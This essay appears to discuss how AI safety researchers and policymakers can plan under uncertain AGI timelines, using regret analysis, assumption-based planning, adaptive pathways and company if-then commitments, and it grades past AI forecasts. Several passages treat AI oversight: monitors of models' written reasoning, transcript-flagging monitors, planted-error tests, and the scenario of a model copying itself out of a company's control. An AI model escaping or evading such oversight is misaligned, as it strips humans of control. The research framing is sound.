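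In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would happen "over decades", because organisations are slow to change how they work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain that this delay doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool. Programs that are far faster than people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

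Resilience is a good response to many kinds of damage, but only if some society is left to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the American government has done little to build it, even where people who disagree about AI support the same measures. Resilience takes time to build, and even a policy that helps in every future has to be in place before the shock comes, so the date matters more than its supporters suggest.

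### Disagreement about what lasts

People who set dates aside can still give opposite advice. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date as a "hard call" they can't make, but say they know AI smarter than humans would be lethally dangerous. They want the world to act before anyone knows when such AI will come. Narayanan and Kapoor are also unwilling to plan around a date, but they warn against concentrating control over AI, which they think a defence against superintelligence would require.

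Shah and colleagues differ from both. They agree with Yudkowsky that AI might improve itself very quickly in calendar time, but they don't expect jumps in capability relative to the effort put in, so they think researchers can learn from one generation of models how to handle the next. This disagreement matters more to a safety researcher than whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2034. If Shah and colleagues are right, testing today's models is the best preparation available. If they are wrong, the tests might go well until a generation of models fails in a way that can't be undone.

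### From a dynamic to a project

Suppose a researcher accepts that AI will surpass the people who check its work on one kind of task after another, and she is choosing between two projects. One would train panels of human experts to judge AI-written code more accurately. The other is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI's work, for example by having one model point out possible flaws in another's code.

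The dynamic favours the second project whether AI overtakes the experts in 2028 or in 2040. The experts will improve a little with training and then stop, while the helper can improve along with the model it checks. The first project might well be more useful next year, but it becomes less useful as AI pulls further ahead of the experts.

She can also say in advance what would change her mind. If models levelled off near the standard of the best human programmers despite much more computation, she would have reason to doubt the dynamic, and the panels would look better. Her project could also fail even if the dynamic holds, so she could test it by planting errors in code and counting how many the judges catch. For example, judges working alone might catch 70% of the errors in one model's code and 50% of the subtler errors in a stronger model's code. If judges with an AI helper catch 85% in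 both cases, the helper is making up for the added subtlety. If their rate falls from 85% to 60%, it isn't, and she should stop claiming that her method will scale.

### Ranking projects without a rate

Knowing only the direction of a trend isn't enough to rank projects with different lead times. "AI will outgrow human checkers" is true whether it happens in two years or twenty, but a six-year theory project would finish in time only in the second case. Shah and colleagues set foundational research aside because of a claim about dates, that powerful AI might arrive by 2030.

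One reply is that choosing between a quick project and a slow one often requires only a very rough estimate of when AI will arrive. If the quick project is sure to finish in time and is worth 1, a slow project worth M with a probability q of finishing in time is better whenever M × q is greater than 1. If the slow project would be worth ten times as much, the researcher needs to know only whether its chance of finishing in time is above 10%. Ord argues that the chance of AI arriving first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

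People can also put rough bounds on how long a dynamic will last. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap between the arrival of AGI and its spread through society is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten. So the chance that the gap lasts at least five years is between 50% and 75%. That is enough to justify a five-year project on how hospitals should supervise AI, even one that starts on the day AGI arrives, provided the work is useful only before the technology has spread.

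These replies work, but accepting them means giving up part of the original position, because a dynamic with bounds on its speed is a forecast with wide error bars. The remaining advice is to check whether any speed within those bounds would change a decision and, if none would, to stop arguing about the year.

### Claims that nothing could contradict

A claim can also last because it rules out so little. "AI will keep improving" would be true after a decade of slow progress or a week of explosive progress, and it gives a researcher no reason to choose one project over another. Even Sutton's lesson has this weakness. He says that human knowledge always helps in the short term and loses in the long run, so a defender can dismiss any success for human knowledge by saying the long run hasn't arrived yet.

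A claim about a lasting dynamic can be tested if it says what it rules out. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which makes it about 1,000 times larger after five years. A supporter of Sutton could say that if a method built on human knowledge still beats the general ones in some field after a thousandfold increase, the lesson doesn't hold there. Shah and colleagues similarly test continuity by saying that a model should not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in a single step, though they are less clear about how many surprises would count as too many.

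### Convenient dynamics

Researchers may also call a dynamic robust because it favours the work they already do. Someone who has spent ten years on a method will easily think of reasons why it will always be needed. Sutton saw this bias among chess researchers, who dismissed the winning program's brute force by saying that people didn't play that way. Ord warns that uncertainty about timelines doesn't let people pick whichever timeline suits them, and the same applies to dynamics.

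Forecasts with dates have the same problem, since someone with a monitor almost ready has an incentive to believe a forecast of 2027. It helps to write the claim down before choosing the project, to ask someone who expects a different future to criticize it, and to check whether it has ever counted against something its holder wanted to do. The assumption that AI progress won't stop at human level does well on this last test, because it implies that the human feedback that companies use to train their models will become less reliable. The assumption of continuity does worse, because it supports building more capable models and testing them along the way, which a company would want to do anyway. It therefore needs better evidence than the others.

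## The case for plans that hold up across many futures

A plan that relies on a lasting dynamic is only as sound as the prediction that it will last, and people disagree about that too. Researchers who study deep uncertainty start from such disagreements. They look for plans that would do acceptably whoever is right, and they write down in advance what would make them change course.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses "deep uncertainty" to cover disagreement about how good or bad outcomes would be, as well as about models and probabilities. To show why a single forecast is a poor basis for a plan, the book describes an 1893 survey in which the American Press Association asked 74 commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, while another thought three hours would be a long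 day's work. Some of the commentators were reasonably accurate, but nobody in 1893 could have said which ones would be.

A varied collection of predictions may contain something close to what happens, even if no one can identify it beforehand. Most experience of planning with such collections comes from the military, water management and climate policy. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still thinks that searching for predictions can do harm, and that people should manage uncertainty through their choice of actions instead of waiting for science to reduce it.

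### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robust Decision Making is the most elaborate of these methods. A team begins by listing the actions it could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the measures it will use to judge results, and the relationships that connect them. A foundation that funds AI safety might list grants of one, three and five years as its actions. Its uncertainties could include when AI will automate most AI research and whether today's safety methods will still work on that AI. It might judge results by how many serious failures researchers catch in time. It would also need an account, or several competing ones, of how grants lead to usable safety methods.

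A computer then combines these into hundreds, thousands or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one guess about how the world works with one available plan. The software may look just like a forecasting model, but a forecaster tries to leave out futures that won't happen. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures, which people can strike out later, than risk missing one in which the plan fails.

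The team scores each plan by its regret, which is the gap between what the plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. For plan j in future f,

Regret(j, f) = maxₖ Performance(k, f) − Performance(j, f)

where k runs through all the available plans. A robust plan has low regret across a wide range of futures and under the different values that people bring to the decision. Once the team has a promising candidate, the computer searches for futures in which it does badly. The team changes the plan to deal with those and runs the search again. A few bad futures usually remain at the end, and the team has to decide whether to accept the risk.

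Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, judging each plan by four different sets of values. No fixed level of environmental effort did well across the futures they tested. After rejecting several candidates, they arrived at a plan that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts policy every year to reach them, unless the cost gets too high. Colleagues acting as interested groups then invented surprises, and the team tested the plan against those too. It did well in most futures and badly in a few, so the team described the risk of adopting it.

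Lempert and colleagues find that robust plans often change as new information comes in. They also warn that people sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice.

### A regret table

As a small example of this analysis, suppose a safety team can spend the next few years on fast work (such as monitors for current models), foundational theory, or a mixture of the two. It considers futures in which advanced AI arrives in 2, 6 or 15 years. The table gives an invented score for each plan in each future, with the regret in brackets.

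| Plan | 2 years | 6 years | 15 years | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 8 (0) | 4 (2) | 2 (8) | 8 | 5.6 |
| Foundational work | 0 (8) | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 8 | 3.8 |
| Mixture | 5 (3) | 5 (1) | 6 (4) | 4 | 5.2 |

If AI arrives in 15 years, the best plan scores 10 and fast work scores 2, so the regret of fast work is 8. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here that plan is the mixture, which is not the best plan in any of the three futures but is never more than 4 points behind the best.

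The last column gives expected values for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three futures. Fast work has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.6, which is higher than the mixture's.

The two rules lead to different choices because minimax regret doesn't use the probabilities, while expected value is calculated as if they were exact. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how far the probabilities would have to move before the choice changed. If the chance of the six-year future stays at 30% and the rest shifts between the other two, fast work has the highest expected value when the chance of the two-year future is above about 44%. Foundational work has the highest when that chance is below about 34%, and the mixture has the highest in between.

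A team that trusts its 50% estimate to within five points should therefore do fast work. A team that could as easily have said 30% has good reason to choose the mixture, which falls 0.4 points short of the best plan whether the true figure is 30% or 50%. Fast work would fall 1.4 points short at 30%, and foundational work would fall 1.8 points short at 50%. This partly answers the AI Futures Project's complaint that "extreme uncertainty" gives no guidance until someone attaches numbers to it. The team still needs a number, but only one precise enough to show which side of a threshold it falls on.

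The scores matter as much as the probabilities. Toby Ord argued for long projects on the grounds that they might do 10 or 100 times as much good as quick ones. If foundational work scored 20 in the 15-year future instead of 10, its expected value would rise to 5.8 and it would be the best option under both rules.

Hedging can also be the wrong aim. Suppose any score below 9 means disaster. Only foundational work reaches 9, and only if AI takes 15 years, so a team that believed this should choose foundational work and hope AI takes that long. The mixture would keep regret low but fail in every future. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, notes that even a plan with zero regret may turn out badly, because all the available plans may be bad. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness suits people who want to limit their losses more than people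 who need a rare, very large gain. Safety researchers who think the world is heading for catastrophe by default may be in the second group.

A field can hedge without every researcher hedging. If one of two researchers does fast work and the other does foundational work, their average scores are 4, 5 and 6. Their largest regret is 4, the same as if both had chosen the mixture. They score a point lower than they would with the mixture if AI arrives in two years, but neither has to learn two specialities. So a student choosing a doctorate can reasonably ask what the rest of the field is neglecting, as well as how her own project would fare in each future.

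### Starting from a plan's assumptions

A lone researcher can look for weak points in a plan without a computer model. In Assumption-Based Planning, the researcher takes an existing plan and identifies what has to be true for it to work. RAND developed the method for the United States Army, whose planners had found that extrapolating trends worked poorly for very uncertain futures. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps.

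Suppose a doctoral student plans to spend four years building monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning. She first lists the plan's important assumptions, including those so obvious she has never written them down. She assumes, for example, that models will keep reasoning in text, that the text will reflect what they are actually doing, and that companies will let outsiders see it.

In the second step, she looks for assumptions that could plausibly fail within the four years. In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and he focuses on those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The student's first assumption is both, given how well Claude Mythos 5.2 already manages without written reasoning.

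The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is getting weaker. She could track how hard a problem the newest models can solve when they have to answer immediately. The fourth step is to find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. She might publish evidence that readable reasoning helps companies catch misbehaviour, so that they have a reason to preserve it. The fifth step is to find hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption's failure. She might spend one day a week learning to build monitors that read the network's internal activity. Dewar explains the difference with an unreliable car on the evening of a dinner date. Taking the car to be repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour to lend you theirs is a hedging action.

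Outsiders are often better than the planner at the first step. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans all seemed to assume that the economic boom of the late 1990s would continue. When his team pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was taken aback, then agreed to consider one or two downturns. The market fell before the company had properly done this, so the team's correct warning came too late to be of much use.

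There is little hard evidence that any of this improves results. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for years wouldn't settle the matter without a rival plan for comparison. They point instead to planners who found the method useful, which is weak evidence because people can enjoy an exercise that makes no difference. But trying the method takes a student perhaps an afternoon.

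### Futures that nobody listed

The future that occurs may not be among those the planners considered. Lempert and colleagues regard this as the greatest weakness of their method, so they prefer too many futures to too few. A computer can generate a million variations on the arrival date of AI, but none will have two companies merging their research, or a new kind of AI making every existing monitor useless, unless someone has built those possibilities into the model.

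Adding futures creates a problem for minimax regret, because a far-fetched future counts as much as a likely one. Suppose we add a future to the table in which AI takes 40 years and fast work, foundational work and the mixture score 1, 20 and 10. The mixture's largest regret rises to 10 while foundational work's stays at 8, so the rule now selects foundational work, even if everyone gives such a long wait a 1% chance. Savage knew that improbable extremes could have too much effect on his rule's results. Members of a group can also exploit the rule by misstating how much weight they give to each future.

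Lempert and colleagues look for plans with low regret across most futures, discuss the exceptions openly and bring in probabilities late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. This is sensible, but it reintroduces judgements about likelihood. Leaving a future out of the analysis also treats its probability as zero, so people who refuse to give probabilities can't avoid them entirely.

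The better reply to the objection is that a list can be useful without being complete. It only needs to include a future similar enough to the real one to expose the plan's weakness. A student who has prepared for models that stop writing down their reasoning is also fairly well prepared for models that write it in a code nobody can read, even if she never considered that possibility. Popper adds that when a robust plan fails, the consequences are likely to be milder than when a plan designed for one set of circumstances meets different ones. This is plausible for a person with a second skill to fall back on, but less comforting if the failure is an AI system that escapes human control.

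### Sell-by dates and triggers

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) add an order of events to this kind of planning in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They give each action a sell-by date, after which it will no longer meet the plan's objectives. The date differs between scenarios, and they think it only has to be roughly right.

The method has ten steps. Planners set their objectives, then identify where current policy would fall short of them in various futures. They list possible actions, estimate a sell-by date for each, and link the actions into pathways in which a new action begins when the previous one expires. The result looks like a metro map, with transfer stations where planners can switch routes. They choose a few preferred pathways and add signposts, triggers and backup actions. Finally, they write up the plan, carry out its first actions and keep monitoring.

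Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that current policy would work for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten more. Raising the lake's water level by more than a metre, or switching to crops that tolerate drought and salt, would work beyond 2100. They recommended starting with the modest improvements, such as using water more efficiently. To keep the larger changes possible, the government could restrict building near the lake and pay for crop research.

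New modelling then suggested that current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. The first steps would still have made sense, because they were fairly cheap and useful either way. Haasnoot and colleagues greatly simplified the case and relied partly on expert judgement, so the case shows how the method works but not that it beats the alternatives.

Safety methods have sell-by dates too. Suppose a company's staff can check 200 suspicious transcripts a day from its AI agents. Its monitor now flags 50 a day, and the number doubles every four months, so the staff will be overwhelmed in eight months. If an automated checker takes six months to build, the company has to start in month two, when the monitor is flagging about 71 a day. In general,

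trigger level = capacity × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

If the number doubled every two months instead, the trigger would have to be 25 a day, which the company passed some time ago. A trigger set for one growth rate can be useless if growth is faster. To guard against this, the company can set the trigger for the fastest growth it considers plausible, or shorten the lead time, for instance by designing the checker now and leaving only the final work for later.

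Haasnoot and colleagues note that planners usually have to act before the sell-by date, and that some signals are hard to read. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a lasting change could go unnoticed for a long time, while sea level and land use change gradually and are easier to track. For the same reason, an AI test that gives partial credit makes a better signpost than one with an all-or-nothing score.

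### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues apply this way of planning to AGI, advising governments to use forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Military planners pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to deal with, and develop responses to them. For example, they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan for AGI arriving soon in the same way, even if those agencies don't expect it.

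Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems independently. Others depend on the timeline, so strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state their assumptions about timelines and set conditions for revisiting them.

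The evidence that should prompt action also differs by subject. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before its release, so security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities. Help for displaced workers can respond to what happens to jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the programmes to deliver it. Research funding should continue steadily, because stopping and starting is wasteful.

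Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume a long timeline if AI completes weeks-long software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They don't want either milestone to set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, argue about what it means once AI crosses it, and can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond.

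Popper is more in favor of choosing responses in advance, and describes an adaptive plan as a series of if-then statements. A response chosen in advance may be wrong for the circumstances, but a promise to reconsider is easy to keep without changing anything. A researcher might use each where it fits. She could decide now to stop developing a monitor if it misses more than half of the planted failures in two successive models, since she knows what that result would mean. If AI completes a month-long software project, she could set aside a week to review her whole agenda, because the right response would depend on what else had changed.

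Sarma and colleagues concede that the whole approach may be too slow. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, officials may have to make their most important decisions before they have the evidence they are waiting for, and many of the recommended institutions wouldn't be ready in time. They propose beginning at once and putting the quickest measures first. This helps, but the plan still depends on dates more than it seemed to, because a testing institute that takes four years to build won't be ready in futures that leave less time than that.

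### If-then commitments in company policies

AI companies have written if-then commitments into their safety policies. Each commitment specifies a capability and the safeguards that the company must have in place once a model reaches it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares three such schemes: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The companies promise to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. Their policies also state who decides and what documents the company must produce first.

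Planners who work under deep uncertainty recommend commitments of this form. People who expect dangerous AI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 can agree on the same commitment, because it depends on what a model can do. Mengesha finds that the policies have clear internal triggers, but that each mostly treats one type of hazard at a time within one company. The policies had no explicit response to some awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further.

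Anthropic also said that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. One argument for this clause is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents less harm and may let a less careful rival take the lead. Announcing the exception in advance is also more honest than breaking a promise later. But the clause lets the least careful developer weaken everyone's safeguards just when the danger has increased. Mengesha counts it as a relaxation of commitments, although he otherwise wants open, conditional rules of this sort.

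Companies have other reasons to loosen their triggers. Mengesha points out that a trigger that goes off too easily loses credibility and creates pressure to relax the standard, while one that goes off too rarely lets harm build up unnoticed. Precise triggers also limit managers' freedom, which is valuable when they compete with other companies or negotiate with regulators. A company that slows down bears most of the burden, while the benefit is spread across society.

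Uncertainty about where the danger threshold lies makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to contribute less. AI developers could be in the same position, since none knows exactly which capability would be catastrophic or what its rivals would do if they reached it.

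Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file their planned response to a given scenario, the trigger for that response and the resources they had reserved for it. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

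The register would help companies coordinate even if none of its plans were legally binding, because each company would know more about what the others intended. Bonds would add little unless they were large. A company that expects to lose $500 million by delaying a model might choose to forfeit a $20 million bond and ignore its trigger.

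## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Even plans built for many futures need rough forecasts, because anyone who sets a trigger has to guess how soon it will go off. Since 2021, researchers have collected enough numerical predictions about AI to check how accurate such forecasts are. Most forecasters expected AI's abilities to grow more slowly than they did. They also expected little change in jobs and economic growth, and so far they have been right. A few famous predictions were wrong in the other direction, with change expected sooner than it came.

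### Tournaments in 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks, or standard tests. The record on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. AI also scored higher than they expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, but lower on a test of classifying images altered to fool neural networks.

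The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

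| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the gold medal gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. All four outcomes in the table depended on how fast language models improved, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000.

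Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, even in their own fields, although they look better in the table. Both groups expected too much progress in clean technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI because they tend to expect more progress in everything, which happened to be right for AI.

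Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

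A good record for the no-change rule can be misleading. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, where one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. Each quiet year, the first forecaster's squared error is 0.0004 and the second's is zero, so a comparison after 49 quiet years would favor the second, whose forecast is wrong, by about 0.02 in total. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, their errors that year are 0.96 and 1, which puts the first forecaster ahead.

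The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved trust. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100, so this evidence doesn't show that people who worry about extinction forecast better or worse than people who don't.

### Forecasts for a year or two ahead

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people made predictions about a year in advance.

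| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
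| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were helped by OpenAI's announcement of results for its o3 model around the time of the survey, when the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 24%. Most of them also came from a community that expects rapid progress. Half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But this half was no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so views on when machines will outperform people don't explain the forecasters' success.

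The survey's forecasters were most wrong about revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the survey's starting figure was slightly out of date, tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month to record what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Some of the panel's forecasts have gone out of date within weeks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 predicted that AI would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the test had only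 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach that year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

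Even forecasters with excellent records made this mistake. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the survey about 2025. In January 2026, she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a figure she had already raised in case progress was speeding up. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record was then about five hours, and that within two months METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

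### Mathematics and money

The largest forecasting error so far was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median forecast was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

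Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, uses the survey in a comparison of many forecasts from the previous 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He usually predicted faster progress than other people did, but his forecasts were still too slow. He gave a 7% chance to a solution of this kind by the end of 2027, and he predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026.

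Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### How AI 2027 has done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of real AI progress with the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. For example, if the scenario gave AI six months to reach some score and it took nine, progress would be at 67% of the predicted pace. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%. They later added that data up to July suggested about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

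The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely by measure, which a researcher reading only the overall figure would miss. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than it predicted for its leading company, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The forecasters graded their own work, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check.

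The change in pace changes the dates considerably. The scenario, published in April 2025, put the move from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the move would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, it would run from about June 2027 to September 2028. The August regrading therefore moved the start by about six months, although the forecasters warned that progress might not continue at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace.

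In November, Lifland and colleagues found that the world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on one crucial measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is quite uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month lead could easily be wrong too.

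The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario is still far too fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he gets an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, which is 133 times his central estimate for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes). He has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. The benchmark scores could still be correct, but predictions based on them of when AI could do a researcher's job might be far too early.

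### Predictions that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects well-known public predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Only one had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site counted the other four as misses. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

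Todd is much kinder to company leaders. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The two accounts differ partly because the site grades predictions against a deadline, while Todd considers how late they were. A prediction that comes true four months late is a miss on the site, but it could still have been very useful to a researcher starting a two-year project. The site's rules also affect Hinton's grade, because it judged him on how many radiologists had jobs, and AI could outperform radiologists without replacing them.

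### Correcting for the shared error

Many forecasts of AI's abilities have been too slow, but forecasters can correct specific mistakes instead of simply predicting faster progress next time. Todd found two in his own forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. By that reasoning, a score of 10% would next rise to 12%, whereas another doubling would take it to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes.

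Applying the same correction to every forecast would be risky. Suppose someone had taken the median forecasts for 2025 in the table above and increased every predicted benchmark gain by 30%. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath would have got worse.

Some of the apparent bias may come from the choice of questions. People write questions about benchmarks because a computer can score them, and AI companies can train models on such tasks for the same reason. Questions about messy office work might have made the same forecasters look too optimistic. The best evidence against this explanation is that forecasters also badly underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding the product useful.

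Claims about what "good forecasters" think of AI also depend on who chose the forecasters. Sempere points out that his own group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the superforecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its tournament.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some experts doubt the run of underestimates needs a special explanation. A sound method can err repeatedly in the same direction if every question depends on the same unexpected speed-up. But by 2026 forecasters had seen the speed-up, and many still underestimated progress. It seems reasonable to forecast somewhat faster AI progress on checkable tasks, and to leave forecasts about jobs and the wider economy unchanged until there is similar evidence about them.

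### Accuracy at longer range

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the political experts in Tetlock's earlier studies declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

Some subjects are easier to predict over long periods than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of countries. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

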